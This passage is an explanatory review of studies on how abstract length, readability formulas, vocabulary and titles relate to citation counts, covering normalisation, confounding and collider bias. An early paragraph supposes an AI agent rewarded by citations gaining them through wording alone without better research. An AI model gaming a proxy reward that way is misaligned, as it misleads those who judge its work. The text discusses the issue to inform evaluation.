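# How writing style, readability and titles affect citations

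## What is measured, and why style and citations are hard to separate

A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that list it as a source, and it serves as a rough and much-criticised measure of the paper's influence. People who study science statistically have long looked for features of papers that go with high counts. Writing style is one of the easiest features to measure, because a program can extract it from millions of abstracts. The results conflict. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2022), a review for the four UK higher education funding bodies, lists some studies that linked longer titles to more citations, some that linked them to fewer, and some that found no link.

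These studies try to measure how many more citations a paper gets when the same work is presented better. The answer is relevant to AI training as well as to advice for authors, because citations could serve as a proxy reward for an AI agent that writes papers, meaning a measurable substitute for the quality people want. The agent would then be rewarded for any citations it gained through wording alone, without doing better research.

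### Presentation and substance

A paper's substance is its question, methods, data and supported findings. Its presentation is whatever can change while the substance stays the same, including the title, wording, order, emphasis and length. Adding a control group, for example, changes the substance. Findings count as substance only if the data support them, so writing "causes" where the data show only that two things occur together changes the presentation.

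The line between style and content is not sharp, as a theorem about graphs (sets of points with lines joining some of them) shows. One paper might state that the points can be split into two classes, with every line running between the classes, exactly when every closed walk has even length. A closed walk follows lines from point to point and ends where it began. A rewritten version might state that the points can be coloured with two colours, with no line joining two points of the same colour, exactly when the graph has no odd cycle, which is a closed walk of odd length that visits no point twice before it returns. The two statements are logically equivalent, but the second is easier to use. Someone fitting exams into two time slots would know to look for an odd cycle of clashing exams, and may cite the paper for it.

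By the definition, only presentation has changed, but moving from closed walks to cycles requires a short proof (that every odd closed walk contains an odd cycle), which a mathematician could fairly call a result. A usable rule is to count a restatement as substance if it needs a proof and as presentation otherwise. Many clearer statements that count as presentation under this rule still help readers, so it would be wrong to treat every citation gained through presentation as undeserved.

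### Counting citations

Citation counts are badly skewed. Most papers collect a few citations and a small number collect hundreds, so an average of raw counts depends heavily on a handful of papers. If the five papers published in a field in one year have 0, 1, 3, 7 and 89 citations, the average is 20 and four of the five fall below it. The paper with 7 citations is the second most cited, but its score relative to the average is only 7 ÷ 20 = 0.35.

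Logarithms fix most of this. *Three practical field normalised alternative indicator formulae for research evaluation* (2016) proposes replacing each count c by ln(1 + c), the natural logarithm of the count plus one, before any averaging. The 1 is there because zero has no logarithm. The method suits the data, since counts from a single field and year come fairly close to a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms roughly follow a bell curve. The normalised citation count is then:

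ln(1 + c) ÷ (average of ln(1 + c) over all papers from the same field and year)

In the example, the five logarithms are 0, 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 4.50, and their average is 1.73. The paper with 7 citations now scores 1.20, and the paper with 89 scores 2.60, compared with 4.45 under the raw method.

Papers are compared within a field and a year because older papers have had longer to collect citations and some fields cite far more than others. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, made this adjustment for 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. They took the counts from the Scopus database in 2024, which gave every paper at least three years to collect citations. *The misuse of the nonlinear field normalization method* (2023) gives the formula for a similar measure, the citation z-score, which subtracts the field-and-year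 average from ln(1 + c) and divides the result by the standard deviation. The score is a paper's distance from the average in standard deviations.

Didegah and Thelwall, in *Which Factors Help Authors Produce the Highest Impact Research?*, used raw rather than normalised citation counts for about 48,000 papers in three broad areas and included publication year in their statistical model. They acknowledge the drawback that specialities within an area as wide as "social sciences" have different citation levels. If those specialities also have different writing habits, the model can wrongly attribute their citation differences to writing style.

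### Readability formulas

A readability formula computes a score from surface counts, such as words per sentence and syllables per word. Three of them recur in the citation literature:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Flesch–Kincaid Grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Gunning Fog = 0.4 × [(words ÷ sentences) + 100 × (complex words ÷ words)]

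A complex word is one with three or more syllables. A higher Flesch Reading Ease score means easier text. Flesch–Kincaid and Fog estimate the years of US schooling a reader needs, so higher scores mean harder text.

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) derived the Flesch–Kincaid formula in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* by testing 531 US Navy enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals. They deleted every fifth word and asked the sailors to fill the gaps. They gave a passage a grade level when half of the sailors reading at that grade could restore at least 35 per cent of the missing words, then used regression to set the weights for sentence length and syllables. The formula thus predicts how well recruits cope with a manual, and it was not fitted to scientists reading abstracts. Kincaid and colleagues put the accuracy of such formulas at about one grade.

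Here is an invented abstract in a plain version and a dense one, reporting the same trial.

> We asked whether a daily walk lowers blood pressure. We split two hundred adults into two groups at random. One group walked for thirty minutes each day. After three months, its mean blood pressure was five points lower than that of the other group.

> This randomised trial tested whether daily walking lowers blood pressure in two hundred adults. After three months, those assigned to walk for thirty minutes a day had a mean blood pressure five points lower than the comparison group.

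| | Plain | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 44 | 42 |
| Sentences | 4 | 2 |
| Syllables | 58 | 80 |
| Words of three or more syllables | 0 | 8 |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 84.2 | 24.4 |
| Flesch–Kincaid Grade | 4.3 | 15.1 |
| Gunning Fog | 4.4 | 16.0 |

For the plain version, the Flesch score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 11 − 84.6 × 1.318 = 84.2. The rewrite raises the score by 60 points and lowers the schooling needed to read the text by about eleven years, while describing the same trial. The dense version is realistic. In *The readability of scientific texts is decreasing over time*, Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues (2017) scored 709,577 abstracts from 123 journals. Of those from 2015, 22 per cent scored below zero, and a score of 0 to 30 already indicates text for college graduates.

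The formulas don't measure meaning, sentence order, grammar or how familiar a word is. Changing "lower" to "higher" in the last sentence of the plain version reverses the finding but leaves all three scores the same. Reversing the order of its four sentences makes the abstract incoherent, again without changing the scores. Adding a full stop in the middle of the dense version's second sentence raises its Flesch Reading Ease by 7 points, even where this breaks the grammar. Kincaid and colleagues note that splitting sentences is a simple way to change a score. The formulas treat "sheaf", with one syllable, as easier than "tomorrow", with three, although most readers who aren't mathematicians would find "tomorrow" easier.

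Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, report two objections to using such formulas on scientific writing. The first is that long words and sentences may be appropriate in a technical text. The second is that syllable counts cannot capture how easy a text is to read, and scores based on statistical language models have proved more accurate. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues, who rely on such scores, concede that the formulas do not measure the complexity of the ideas or the coherence of the text, and that editing a text only to raise its score does not necessarily make it clearer.

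Counting sentences takes care, because a program that treats every full stop as the end of a sentence will count an extra one in each "E. coli". Plavén-Sigray and colleagues wrote rules to remove such cases.

Researchers often respond to these worries by computing several readability formulas. Didegah and Thelwall computed seven, and Flesch Reading Ease correlated with the other six at about 0.8. This is only weak reassurance, because formulas built from nearly the same counts should agree. Plavén-Sigray and colleagues ran a more useful check on 143,957 full articles. The Flesch score of the abstract correlated at 0.60 with that of the whole text, which makes an abstract's readability a fair but loose proxy for its paper's.

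### The paths between presentation and citations

If a study finds that papers with clearer abstracts have more citations, part of that link may come from confounders, which affect both presentation and citations and so link them without one causing the other. Part may also come through mediators, the steps by which presentation affects citations. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains the difference with arrows: a mediator sits on the path from cause to effect, so any influence that passes through it is part of the cause's effect.

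```
Confounding (a rewrite would gain nothing):
  presentation <- substance -> citations
  presentation <- field     -> citations
  presentation <- authors   -> citations
  presentation <- journal   -> citations

Mediation (a rewrite would gain something):
  presentation -> acceptance -> journal -> citations
  presentation -> found in a search -> read -> understood -> citations
```

A paper's results affect how it is written, because some results are easier to state than others. A large, clean effect fits in one short sentence, while a finding that holds only in certain groups under certain conditions needs a longer one. If clean effects also attract more citations, short sentences will appear to attract them even if their length has no effect. The bias can also favor longer text, because a paper with more findings needs a longer abstract and gives other researchers more reasons to cite it.

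Abstract length varies by field. In the 17 million papers that Cunningham and colleagues analysed, abstracts averaged 129 words in mathematics and 233 in agriculture and food science. If a study pools those fields without normalising, abstract length will predict citations whenever the fields' citation rates differ, even if no reader in either field cares about length. Journal rules can have a similar effect. *Science* limits abstracts to 125 words, according to Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review. Its papers collect many citations for reasons unrelated to the limit, but in a sample that mixes journals they make short abstracts seem to attract citations. Style and citations may also both depend on the author, since a well-known researcher may have more practice at writing and more colleagues watching for the next paper.

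Style may also affect citations indirectly. A clear manuscript may persuade reviewers and so reach a better journal. A title containing common search terms makes the paper easier to find. A reader who understands the main claim can use it, and perhaps cite it. But each of these steps can fail separately. *Do Linguistic Style and Readability of Scientific Abstracts affect their Virality?* (2012) found that the most downloaded papers had easier abstracts than a baseline group, the most bookmarked had harder ones, and the most cited did not differ from the baseline. The comparison does not establish causes, but it gives some reason to doubt that whatever gets a paper downloaded also gets it cited.

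### Why controlling for the journal is no cure

To control for something is to compare only papers that are alike in it, or to use a statistical model to the same effect. The journal is an obvious candidate, because each journal has its own readership, prestige and length limits. *Utilising structural causal models to improve the study of science* (2024) gives the standard advice to control for confounders and usually leave mediators alone. But the journal is both a confounder, because its rules shape the published text, and a mediator, because the quality of the submitted text helped to decide which journal took the paper.

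A study that compares papers only within the same journal misses any citations a paper gains because better writing got it into a stronger journal. In a hypothetical case, papers in a strong journal average 20 citations and papers in a weaker one average 5. Rewriting a manuscript raises its chance of acceptance at the strong journal from 20 to 30 per cent and has no other effect. If the strong journal rejects it, the weaker one publishes it. The rewrite raises the manuscript's expected citations from 8 to 9.5, a gain of almost a fifth, but a within-journal comparison would find no effect.

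*Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) estimates how much the journal itself affects a paper's citations. It matched 727,186 preprints from arXiv, a free archive where physicists and mathematicians post papers before publication, to their published versions. A journal cannot influence the citations a preprint receives before it appears there, so those citations help show how citable the paper is by itself. Traag's model separates this underlying citation rate from a multiplier for each journal, which represents the journal's effect. Journals with high average citations tended both to select more citable papers and to increase the citations those papers received. Across fields and years, a journal's average citations correlated at 0.54 with the underlying rate of its papers and at 0.45 with its multiplier.

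The journal can greatly amplify a paper's citations. By the central estimates of Traag's model, a condensed-matter paper with about 200 citations after publication in *Nature* in 2016 would have had fewer than 10 had it stayed on arXiv. Traag treats this as an illustration with wide uncertainty. The model applies one multiplier to every paper in a journal, and its data come mostly from physics and mathematics. Still, if presentation even slightly affects which journal publishes a paper, a study that controls for journal may miss most of the citation gain.

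Collider bias is a further problem and is easier to miss. A collider is a common effect of two causes, and comparing only cases that share it can create a correlation between the causes. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* gives the example of two independent diseases that become negatively correlated among hospital patients, because either one is enough for admission. Journals select papers similarly. If either strong substance or good writing can get a manuscript accepted, then the badly written papers in a good journal are there because their substance is unusually strong. That substance then attracts citations, so within the journal clumsy prose appears to increase them. This could produce some of the reported links between difficult abstracts and high citation counts, although nobody can tell how much from the counts alone.

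Estimates of the link between style and citations measure different things depending on whether they control for the journal, and the true effect of style need not lie between them. Didegah and Thelwall put each journal's impact factor (the average citations its recent articles receive) into the same model as abstract readability, so their readability figure describes any association that remains among papers from journals of similar standing.

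Adjusting for substance itself would be better, if someone could measure it. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had the same problem when they estimated whether posting a preprint before review raises a paper's chance of acceptance at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They judged quality hard to estimate and corrected for it indirectly, using later citation counts. That correction doesn't work for studies of style and citations, because citations are the outcome under study.

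### Reading the effect sizes

Studies report their results in several ways. One is a rank correlation, usually Spearman's, which ranks the papers by style score and by citations and measures how well the two rankings agree. It runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no tendency to rise or fall together) to 1 (the same order). It ignores the size of the gaps between papers, so the paper with 89 citations cannot dominate the result, but it also doesn't show how many citations a difference in style is associated with.

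A percentage difference in citations is measured per unit of something else. In Didegah and Thelwall's model, one extra point of journal impact factor goes with 31.9 per cent more citations in chemistry and 15.6 per cent more in biology and biochemistry. Comparing these figures with a percentage per extra word of abstract is meaningless without knowing how much impact factors and abstract lengths vary. The starting number of citations also matters, since 10 per cent more than 5 citations is only half a citation.

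A difference in standard deviations of log citations can be converted to a percentage difference in citations if the size of the standard deviation is known. *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles* (2015) cites variances of 1.0 to 1.8 for log citations in 20 subject categories, excluding papers with no citations. The standard deviation is therefore about 1.0 to 1.3, and a gain of 0.1 standard deviations raises citations by about 11% to 14%.

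The table compares these measures for bell-shaped data with a log variance of 1.3. The second column gives the chance that, of two papers picked at random, the one with the higher style score also has more citations. The third column gives the difference in citations associated with a difference of one standard deviation in style.

| Correlation | Higher-scoring paper has more citations | Difference in citations | Papers needed for significance |
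|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.3% | 1% | about 38,000 |
| 0.05 | 51.6% | 6% | about 1,500 |
| 0.10 | 53.2% | 12% | about 380 |
| 0.30 | 59.7% | 41% | about 40 |

The last column shows why statistical significance means so little in this literature. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce a result at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. For a correlation, the chance variation is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of papers. With a million papers that is 0.001, so any correlation beyond about 0.002 in either direction is significant. A correlation of 0.01 passes by a wide margin, but someone using it to guess which of two papers was cited more would be right about 503 times in a thousand, instead of 500 by chance.

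Small samples have the opposite problem. The 2022 review by Kousha and Thelwall lists a correlation of 0.03 among 545 psychiatry papers as evidence that abstracts with sub-headings attract more citations, but chance alone routinely produces correlations of up to 0.08 in a sample of that size.

Differences in style scores can also be statistically significant but small. *A Structural Shift in the Readability of Ophthalmology Abstracts in Late 2023* reports that, across 198,201 abstracts, median Flesch Reading Ease fell from 30.74 in the two years before October 2023 to 28.35 in the two years after (p < 0.001). The shift is almost certainly real, but it is equivalent to only about six extra syllables in a 200-word abstract.

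## Large text studies of abstracts: readability, length and vocabulary

Most large studies from 2011 to 2022 found that papers with longer and harder-to-read abstracts were cited more, contrary to the usual advice to write briefly and plainly. A few found the reverse, and two analyses from 2026 found slightly more citations for papers with easier abstracts. Many of the samples included tens of thousands of papers or more, so chance explains little of the disagreement. Differences in which papers the researchers compared and how they measured the text explain more of it.

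### Abstract length

The evidence is most consistent for length. Sienkiewicz and Altmann (2016), in *Impact of lexical and sentiment factors on the popularity of scientific papers*, analysed 4.3 million articles from 1995 to 2004 in more than 1,500 journals. They fitted each journal separately, so neither a journal's prestige nor its word limit could produce the result. They also used quantile regression, which fits a line with a chosen share of the papers below it, whereas ordinary regression tracks the average paper. The line with half the papers below it describes typical papers, and the line with 98 per cent below it describes the most cited ones.

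Citations rose with the number of words in the abstract in 96.7 per cent of journals for typical papers and in 83.4 per cent for the most cited papers. By contrast, the relationship between title length and citations changed direction between typical and top papers in many journals. Citations were counted to the end of 2014, so papers from 1995 had nine more years to collect them than papers from 2004. Analysing papers from a single year gave equivalent but noisier results.

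Sienkiewicz and Altmann call the effects weak because the slopes were smaller than 0.5 in most journals, but an effect can be below that limit and still be large. A slope is the change in log citations when a feature increases by one standard deviation, so a slope of 0.5 would mean 65 per cent more citations. They also tested one feature at a time, controlling only for the journal. Having more authors was associated with more citations in 92.5 per cent of journals, so if bigger teams write longer abstracts, some of the apparent effect of length is due to team size.

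In *Ten Simple (Empirical) Rules for Writing Science*, Weinberger, Evans and Allesina (2015) compared more than a million abstracts, published over 17 years in eight disciplines, with the norms for their journals. Their model also accounted for each paper's age, journal, and numbers of authors and references. Shorter abstracts had fewer citations in all eight disciplines. The effect was largest in geology, where an abstract one standard deviation shorter than its journal's average was associated with 7.2 per cent fewer citations.

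With similar controls, Didegah and Thelwall still found that each extra word in an abstract was associated with 0.2 per cent more citations in biology and biochemistry and in the social sciences, and 0.1 per cent more in chemistry. At those rates, an abstract 50 words longer would have about 5 to 10 per cent more citations.

The main evidence in favour of shorter abstracts comes from *The advantage of simple paper abstracts* (Letchford, Preis and Moat, 2016). Among 300,000 highly cited papers, 30,000 from each year between 1999 and 2008, journals with shorter abstracts received slightly more citations per paper. Each extra five-letter word was associated with 0.02 per cent fewer citations, or about 2 per cent fewer for a hundred extra words.

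This is a comparison between journals, and Letchford and colleagues suggested that word limits at prestigious journals could explain it. According to Retraction Watch's *Papers with simpler abstracts are cited more, study suggests* (2016), the trend disappeared when they compared papers within the same journal, year by year. Their result therefore doesn't contradict those of Sienkiewicz and Altmann or Weinberger and colleagues, who compared papers with others in the same journal.

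Thelwall told Retraction Watch that including only highly cited papers was a major limitation. Such a sample can show how very highly cited papers differ from other highly cited papers, but it contains no ordinary papers for comparison.

Long abstracts may be linked to more citations partly because databases sometimes label corrections, comments and short notes as articles. These items may have abstracts of only a few sentences and attract few citations, a possibility Kousha and Thelwall raised in their 2022 review. This could help explain an extreme result by Kostoff in 2007, in which the most cited *Lancet* articles of the late 1990s had abstracts 2.5 to 7 times as long as those of the least cited. But abstract length still predicted citations in Didegah and Thelwall's model, which includes the numbers of pages and references and so should separate most such items from full papers.

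The link between abstract length and citations thus holds within journals and after the obvious controls, but its cause is less clear. Weinberger and colleagues suggest that researchers find papers to cite through search engines, where a longer and more specific abstract matches more queries. If they are right, presentation itself causes some of the gain, and an author could get more citations by adding search terms. But they didn't measure retrieval, and the link could also arise because papers with more findings need longer abstracts.

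Longer abstracts do not seem to be a sign of better research in general. Kousha and Thelwall's study of UK articles compared abstract length with the average score that expert assessors gave to the submitting department's work. The correlation was significantly negative in 12 of 34 subjects and significantly positive in only three. Papers with longer abstracts may still be cited more because they contain more citable results, which a paper can have without being of high quality.

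### Difficulty in the older studies

Most older readability studies found that harder-to-read abstracts had more citations, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly. Gazni's 2011 study of 264,156 articles from five American universities found by far the strongest correlations of any study of individual papers. Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review gives Gazni's correlations between Flesch Reading Ease and citations as −0.469 to −0.821, where a negative value means that easier abstracts had fewer citations.

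The likely reason is averaging. The correlations are for citations per paper, which suggests that Gazni correlated averages over groups of papers rather than values for single papers. *Can ChatGPT be used to predict citation counts* (De Winter, 2024) notes that correlations above 0.5 are rare in this literature and may result from such aggregation.

Field averages can correlate much more strongly than individual papers do. Suppose that a tenth of the variation in readability, and a tenth of the variation in log citations, lies between fields, that the field averages correlate at −0.8, and that readability and citations are unrelated within every field. Across all fields, individual papers will then correlate at only −0.08, and changing an abstract's readability would not affect its citations. Didegah and Thelwall suggest an explanation of this kind for Gazni's result, that harder abstracts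 may be more common in highly cited areas such as the more quantitative fields.

Comparing only highly cited and uncited papers can also exaggerate the link between style and citations. Hu, Wang and Deng (2021), in *Analysis of the scientific literature's abstract writing style and citations*, compared 10,000 highly cited papers with 10,000 uncited ones from 22 subject areas. The abstracts of the highly cited papers had longer sentences, more complex syntax and lower readability. But uncited papers differ from highly cited ones in many other ways, including the journals they appear in and the amount of work they report. *Do Linguistic Style and Readability of Scientific Abstracts affect their Virality?* made a similar comparison in physics and astronomy, with about 3,000 abstracts in each group. The most cited papers averaged 15.8 on the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text,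 and the uncited ones averaged 14.8, but the difference was not significant.

In 2022 Ante studied 135,502 abstracts on 12 emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence and virtual reality. According to Times Higher Education's *Need a citation?*, papers with more complex abstracts were less likely to remain uncited in almost all of these areas, and more likely to reach the top 10 or top 1 per cent in some of the larger or more mature ones. However, the correlations were weak, with de Winter reporting that none exceeded 0.1. Ante also cautioned that the analysis could not determine how far readability influences citations.

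Differences between fields don't fully explain the link, because some of it remains within journals. Sienkiewicz and Altmann found that typical papers with a higher Gunning Fog score, meaning harder text, had more citations in 68.2 per cent of journals. Chance would give about 50 per cent, so the tendency is real, but nearly a third of the journals went the other way. In Weinberger and colleagues' model, abstracts with short sentences had more citations only in mathematics and condensed-matter physics.

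Didegah and Thelwall found a link between readability and citations in only one of their three areas. In biology and biochemistry, an abstract 20 Flesch points easier to read had 6.1 per cent fewer citations. About 60 per cent of their abstracts fell within a 20-point range, and they judged the difference probably too small to be worth considering. They found no significant link in chemistry or the social sciences, and readability did not predict in any of the three areas whether a paper was cited at all.

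The link between complex writing and citations appears even weaker in full papers than in abstracts. Lu, Bu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Linguistic Complexity and Scientific Impact*, analysed the full text of 36,400 biology and 1,797 psychology articles from the publisher PLOS. They divided the articles into the top 1 per cent by normalised citations, the next 9 per cent and the rest, and compared the groups on 12 measures, including sentence length, clauses per sentence and word length. In biology, most measures differed significantly between groups, but the differences were too small to matter in practice. Difficult prose may therefore affect citations only when it is in the abstract, or an abstract may be difficult partly because its author had more material to compress.

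In a smaller 2018 study of 3,229 articles from the journal *Economics Letters*, Dowling, Hammami and Zreik found instead that easier-to-read abstracts had more citations, particularly for papers on methods and macroeconomics. Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review suggests that economics may be an exception. But easier abstracts also had more citations in nearly a third of the journals in the 4.3-million-paper sample, so the same result in one economics journal needs no special explanation.

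Collider bias from how journals select papers may also explain some of the link within journals. None of these models includes a measure of a paper's substance, so they cannot separate that bias from a real preference for difficult text.

### The 2026 results

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, studied 24,772 papers published between 1987 and 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They ranked the papers by citations within each year and compared the top tenth with the bottom tenth. Ranking all years together would have mixed differences in readability with differences in the papers' age, because the average Flesch score of NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 to about 13 over the period.

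Abstracts of the most cited tenth of papers averaged 20.76 on the Flesch scale, where higher scores mean easier text, compared with 18.66 for the least cited tenth. Their sentences were also shorter, averaging 22.0 words against 23.2, which accounts for about 1.3 of the 2.1-point gap under the Flesch formula. The rest comes from their having about one hundredth of a syllable less per word, or one or two fewer syllables in a 150-word abstract.

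The gap is statistically significant, but the two groups overlap almost completely. The reported confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of about 12 Flesch points within each group, so the averages differ by about a sixth of a standard deviation. If someone picked one paper at random from each group, the more cited paper would have the easier abstract about 55 per cent of the time.

Even that overstates the link across all NeurIPS papers, because the comparison leaves out the middle 80 per cent. In bell-shaped data, the averages of the top and bottom tenths are about 3.5 standard deviations apart, so a gap of 0.17 standard deviations in readability between those tenths corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.05 among all the papers.

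Rangarajan and Krishnan argue that papers that are harder to read reach a smaller audience and collect fewer citations. Their comparison holds the venue and year constant, but not the topic or the authors. A theoretical paper may need denser language and also have fewer potential citers than a paper on a widely used method, which could easily produce a correlation of 0.05. Selection at the conference should, if anything, make difficult papers look better cited, so it doesn't explain why papers with easier abstracts were cited more.

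The UK data point the same way. Kousha and Thelwall correlated the Flesch–Kincaid grade of their 99,277 abstracts with field-normalised citations in each of 34 subjects. In several biomedical, scientific and engineering subjects the correlations were weak and usually negative, so harder abstracts had slightly fewer citations. (ChatGPT's quality scores for the same articles clearly rose with difficulty in these subjects.)

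This study avoids several weaknesses of the older ones. It compares citations within narrow fields and years, uses individual articles instead of averages, covers the whole range of citation counts, and excludes the 10% of articles with the shortest abstracts. However, the articles all come from one country, and universities chose them as their best work, which narrows the range of quality and probably weakens any correlation. Kousha and Thelwall also did not control for authors or journals.

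The UK study did not control for journals, which could help explain why it disagrees with Didegah and Thelwall's result for biology. Its correlations include any citations that a paper gains because clear writing helped it get into a better journal, and Didegah and Thelwall's model leaves out most of these. But the two studies also differ in period, country and normalisation, and heavily cited specialities with difficult vocabulary could have produced the small effect in biology.

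### Vocabulary and jargon

Studies of vocabulary also conflict. Weinberger and colleagues found that abstracts with a smaller share of words from a standard English dictionary had more citations, as did those with a smaller share from a list of easy words. Letchford and colleagues, by contrast, found that abstracts whose words were, on average, twice as frequent in general use had 0.70 per cent more citations.

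Rangarajan and Krishnan also cite a 2021 paper by Martínez and Mammola, *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, as evidence that jargon lowers citation counts in biology.

Unusual words often reflect a paper's topic rather than its style. The name of a newly discovered gene or material is missing from most dictionaries, and it may mark a paper in a fast-growing area where all papers collect citations. Replacing the name with a plainer phrase would make the abstract easier to read, but it would not change the paper's topic and might make the paper harder to find. Other technical terms are unnecessary and make an abstract harder to read without adding information. A count of rare words includes both kinds, so its link with citations can be positive in one sample and negative in another even if readers respond to jargon the same way in both.

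The NeurIPS data suggest that much of machine learning's specialist vocabulary is used too rarely to work as shared shorthand. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that abbreviations in NeurIPS abstracts rose from about 1.0 to 2.8 per 100 words between 1987 and 2024. About 89 per cent of the distinct abbreviations appeared fewer than ten times in the whole collection, compared with 79 per cent in an earlier survey of all sciences. They did not test whether papers with more abbreviations were cited less.

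Whether varied vocabulary correlates with more or fewer citations can depend entirely on how variety is measured. Sienkiewicz and Altmann used Herdan's C, which divides the logarithm of the number of different words by the logarithm of the total number of words. An abstract of 100 words with 70 different ones scores 0.92. An abstract of 250 words with 140 different ones scores 0.90, because words repeat more as a text grows.

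By this measure, greater variety went with more citations in only 28.1 per cent of journals, but this result mostly reflected the length of the abstracts. When Sienkiewicz and Altmann compared each abstract's number of different words with the number expected for its length, greater variety went with more citations in 82.1 per cent of journals.

Abstracts with plainer grammar weren't consistently cited more either. In Weinberger and colleagues' data, abstracts with more adjectives and adverbs had more citations. Using the present tense was associated with more citations in biology and psychology but fewer in chemistry and physics, a difference the researchers think may reflect each discipline's customs.

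Abstracts in which keywords made up a larger share of the words had fewer citations in every field. This seems to count against repeating keywords to improve search ranking, but the measure has the same flaw as Herdan's C. Longer abstracts usually contain a smaller share of keywords, so some of the difference in citations may be another effect of length.

### The choice of measure and structured abstracts

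The readability formulas agree with each other much better than with other measures of clarity. In the NeurIPS comparison, 12 of 15 measures gave better scores to the most cited papers. The other three, which give more weight to vocabulary, showed small differences in the other direction. One of these, Dale–Chall, penalises words missing from a list of familiar ones, so the most cited abstracts seem to have had shorter sentences but slightly less familiar words. Switching between the common formulas can therefore reverse the direction of a very weak result, but it cannot make a weak link strong.

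A larger difference appears when a language model rates the text. De Winter asked GPT-4 to rate 2,222 abstracts, published in the journal *PLOS ONE* in early 2022, on 60 qualities such as "accessible", "technical" and "well written". De Winter averaged four sets of ratings and combined related qualities into three scores, including one for accessibility. About two years after publication, abstracts that were easier to read by the Flesch Reading Ease formula had slightly fewer citations (a correlation of −0.05 or −0.06, depending on the database), while those GPT-4 rated as more accessible had slightly more (a correlation between 0.08 and 0.17).

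The two measures correlated only weakly (0.13). GPT-4 can take account of meaning and order, which the formulas ignore, but its ratings probably also reflect the subject. A survey of students' sleep will seem more accessible than a study of protein folding, however well each abstract is written. *PLOS ONE* publishes in all fields, and de Winter did not normalise the citations by field. De Winter also found that abstracts GPT-4 rated as more novel and engaging tended to be harder to read on the Flesch scale (a correlation of −0.21) and to have more citations (0.18), so novelty could explain part of the link between difficult text and citations.

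Structured abstracts, which have sub-headings such as "Methods" and "Results", could also confuse these comparisons. The sub-headings prompt authors to cover more and can break up sentences, so a structured abstract may be longer yet score as easier to read. If the medical journals that require them have unusually high or low citation rates, a study that pools journals will make the difference look like an effect of length or readability.

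Studies disagree on whether articles with structured abstracts are cited more. Didegah and Thelwall cite a 1997 study in which medical articles with structured abstracts had more citations, while Kousha and Thelwall's 2022 review lists a study of 757 clinical articles in which they had fewer. Structured abstracts are used mainly in medicine, so they cannot explain why results conflict in machine learning, physics or economics. Comparing articles within the same journal also removes most of the influence of abstract structure.

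### How large the differences are

For results that can be converted, the table shows the percentage difference in citations between an average abstract and one that is one standard deviation harder to read or longer. One standard deviation is about 12 Flesch points or 63 words, based on de Winter's figures for *PLOS ONE* abstracts, and the table uses these values for the other studies too. Converting correlations to percentages assumes bell-shaped data with a log variance of 1.3, as in the earlier table of effect sizes, so all the figures are approximate.

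| Study | Harder abstract | Longer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Didegah and Thelwall, biology and biochemistry | 4% more | 13% more |
| Didegah and Thelwall, chemistry | no significant link | 7% more |
| Didegah and Thelwall, social sciences | no significant link | 13% more |
| De Winter, *PLOS ONE* | 6–7% more | 5–6% more |
| Rangarajan and Krishnan, NeurIPS | 5% fewer | not tested |
| Letchford and colleagues, between journals | not tested | 1% fewer |

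Papers with longer abstracts still receive more citations in every row that compares papers within one journal or controls for the journal's impact factor. The advantage is roughly 5 to 13 per cent, a range that includes the 7.2 per cent Weinberger and colleagues found in geology. Nobody has shown how much of this advantage a paper would gain by describing the same findings in more words.

The findings are inconsistent on whether easier abstracts are cited more or less. Gazni's very large correlations probably come from averaging, and the other links are small. If those links were entirely causal, making an abstract 20 Flesch points easier would reduce citations by 9 to 11 per cent based on the *PLOS ONE* correlations and by 6 per cent based on Didegah and Thelwall's model for biology, but would increase them by about 9 per cent based on the NeurIPS comparison. Differences this small could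 easily come from the mix of topics within a journal or conference, so even their direction is weak evidence about how rewriting an abstract would affect citations.

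## Large text studies of titles: length, form and humour

More people read a paper's title than any other part of it, and an author can change it without changing the rest. *The advantage of short paper titles* (Letchford, Moat and Preis, 2015) compared title length in characters with citations for the 20,000 most cited papers of each year from 2007 to 2013 in the Scopus database. In every year, papers with shorter titles had more citations. The study gives little support for the advice to write shorter titles, which news reports drew from it.

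The link between shorter titles and more citations was weak. Letchford and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of papers in which the one with the longer title has more citations, minus the share in which it has fewer. For 2010 tau was −0.07, which means the paper with the shorter title had more citations in about 53.5 per cent of pairs. After an adjustment for the journal, tau shrank to −0.02, or 51 per cent of pairs, and the link was significant only for 2007 to 2010.

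It may have vanished for 2011 to 2013 because those papers were new. Letchford and colleagues downloaded the citation counts in late 2014, when papers from 2013 were less than two years old, and chance has a larger effect on the small counts of new papers.

The link was stronger between journals. In 2010, journals whose papers had shorter titles received more citations per paper, with a tau of −0.19. Letchford and colleagues suggest that prestigious journals may restrict title length. *Science*, for example, limits titles to 90 characters, according to The Scientist's *Study Short Headlines Get More Citations*. The researchers also suggest that incremental research may appear under longer titles in less prestigious journals, or that short titles may be easier to understand. Authors could expect to gain citations by shortening their titles only if the last explanation is correct.

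### What a sample of highly cited papers hides

The 140,000 papers made up only 1.1 to 1.5 per cent of those published each year. Like the sample in Letchford and colleagues' study of abstracts, this sample excludes ordinary papers, and excluding them can reverse the result.

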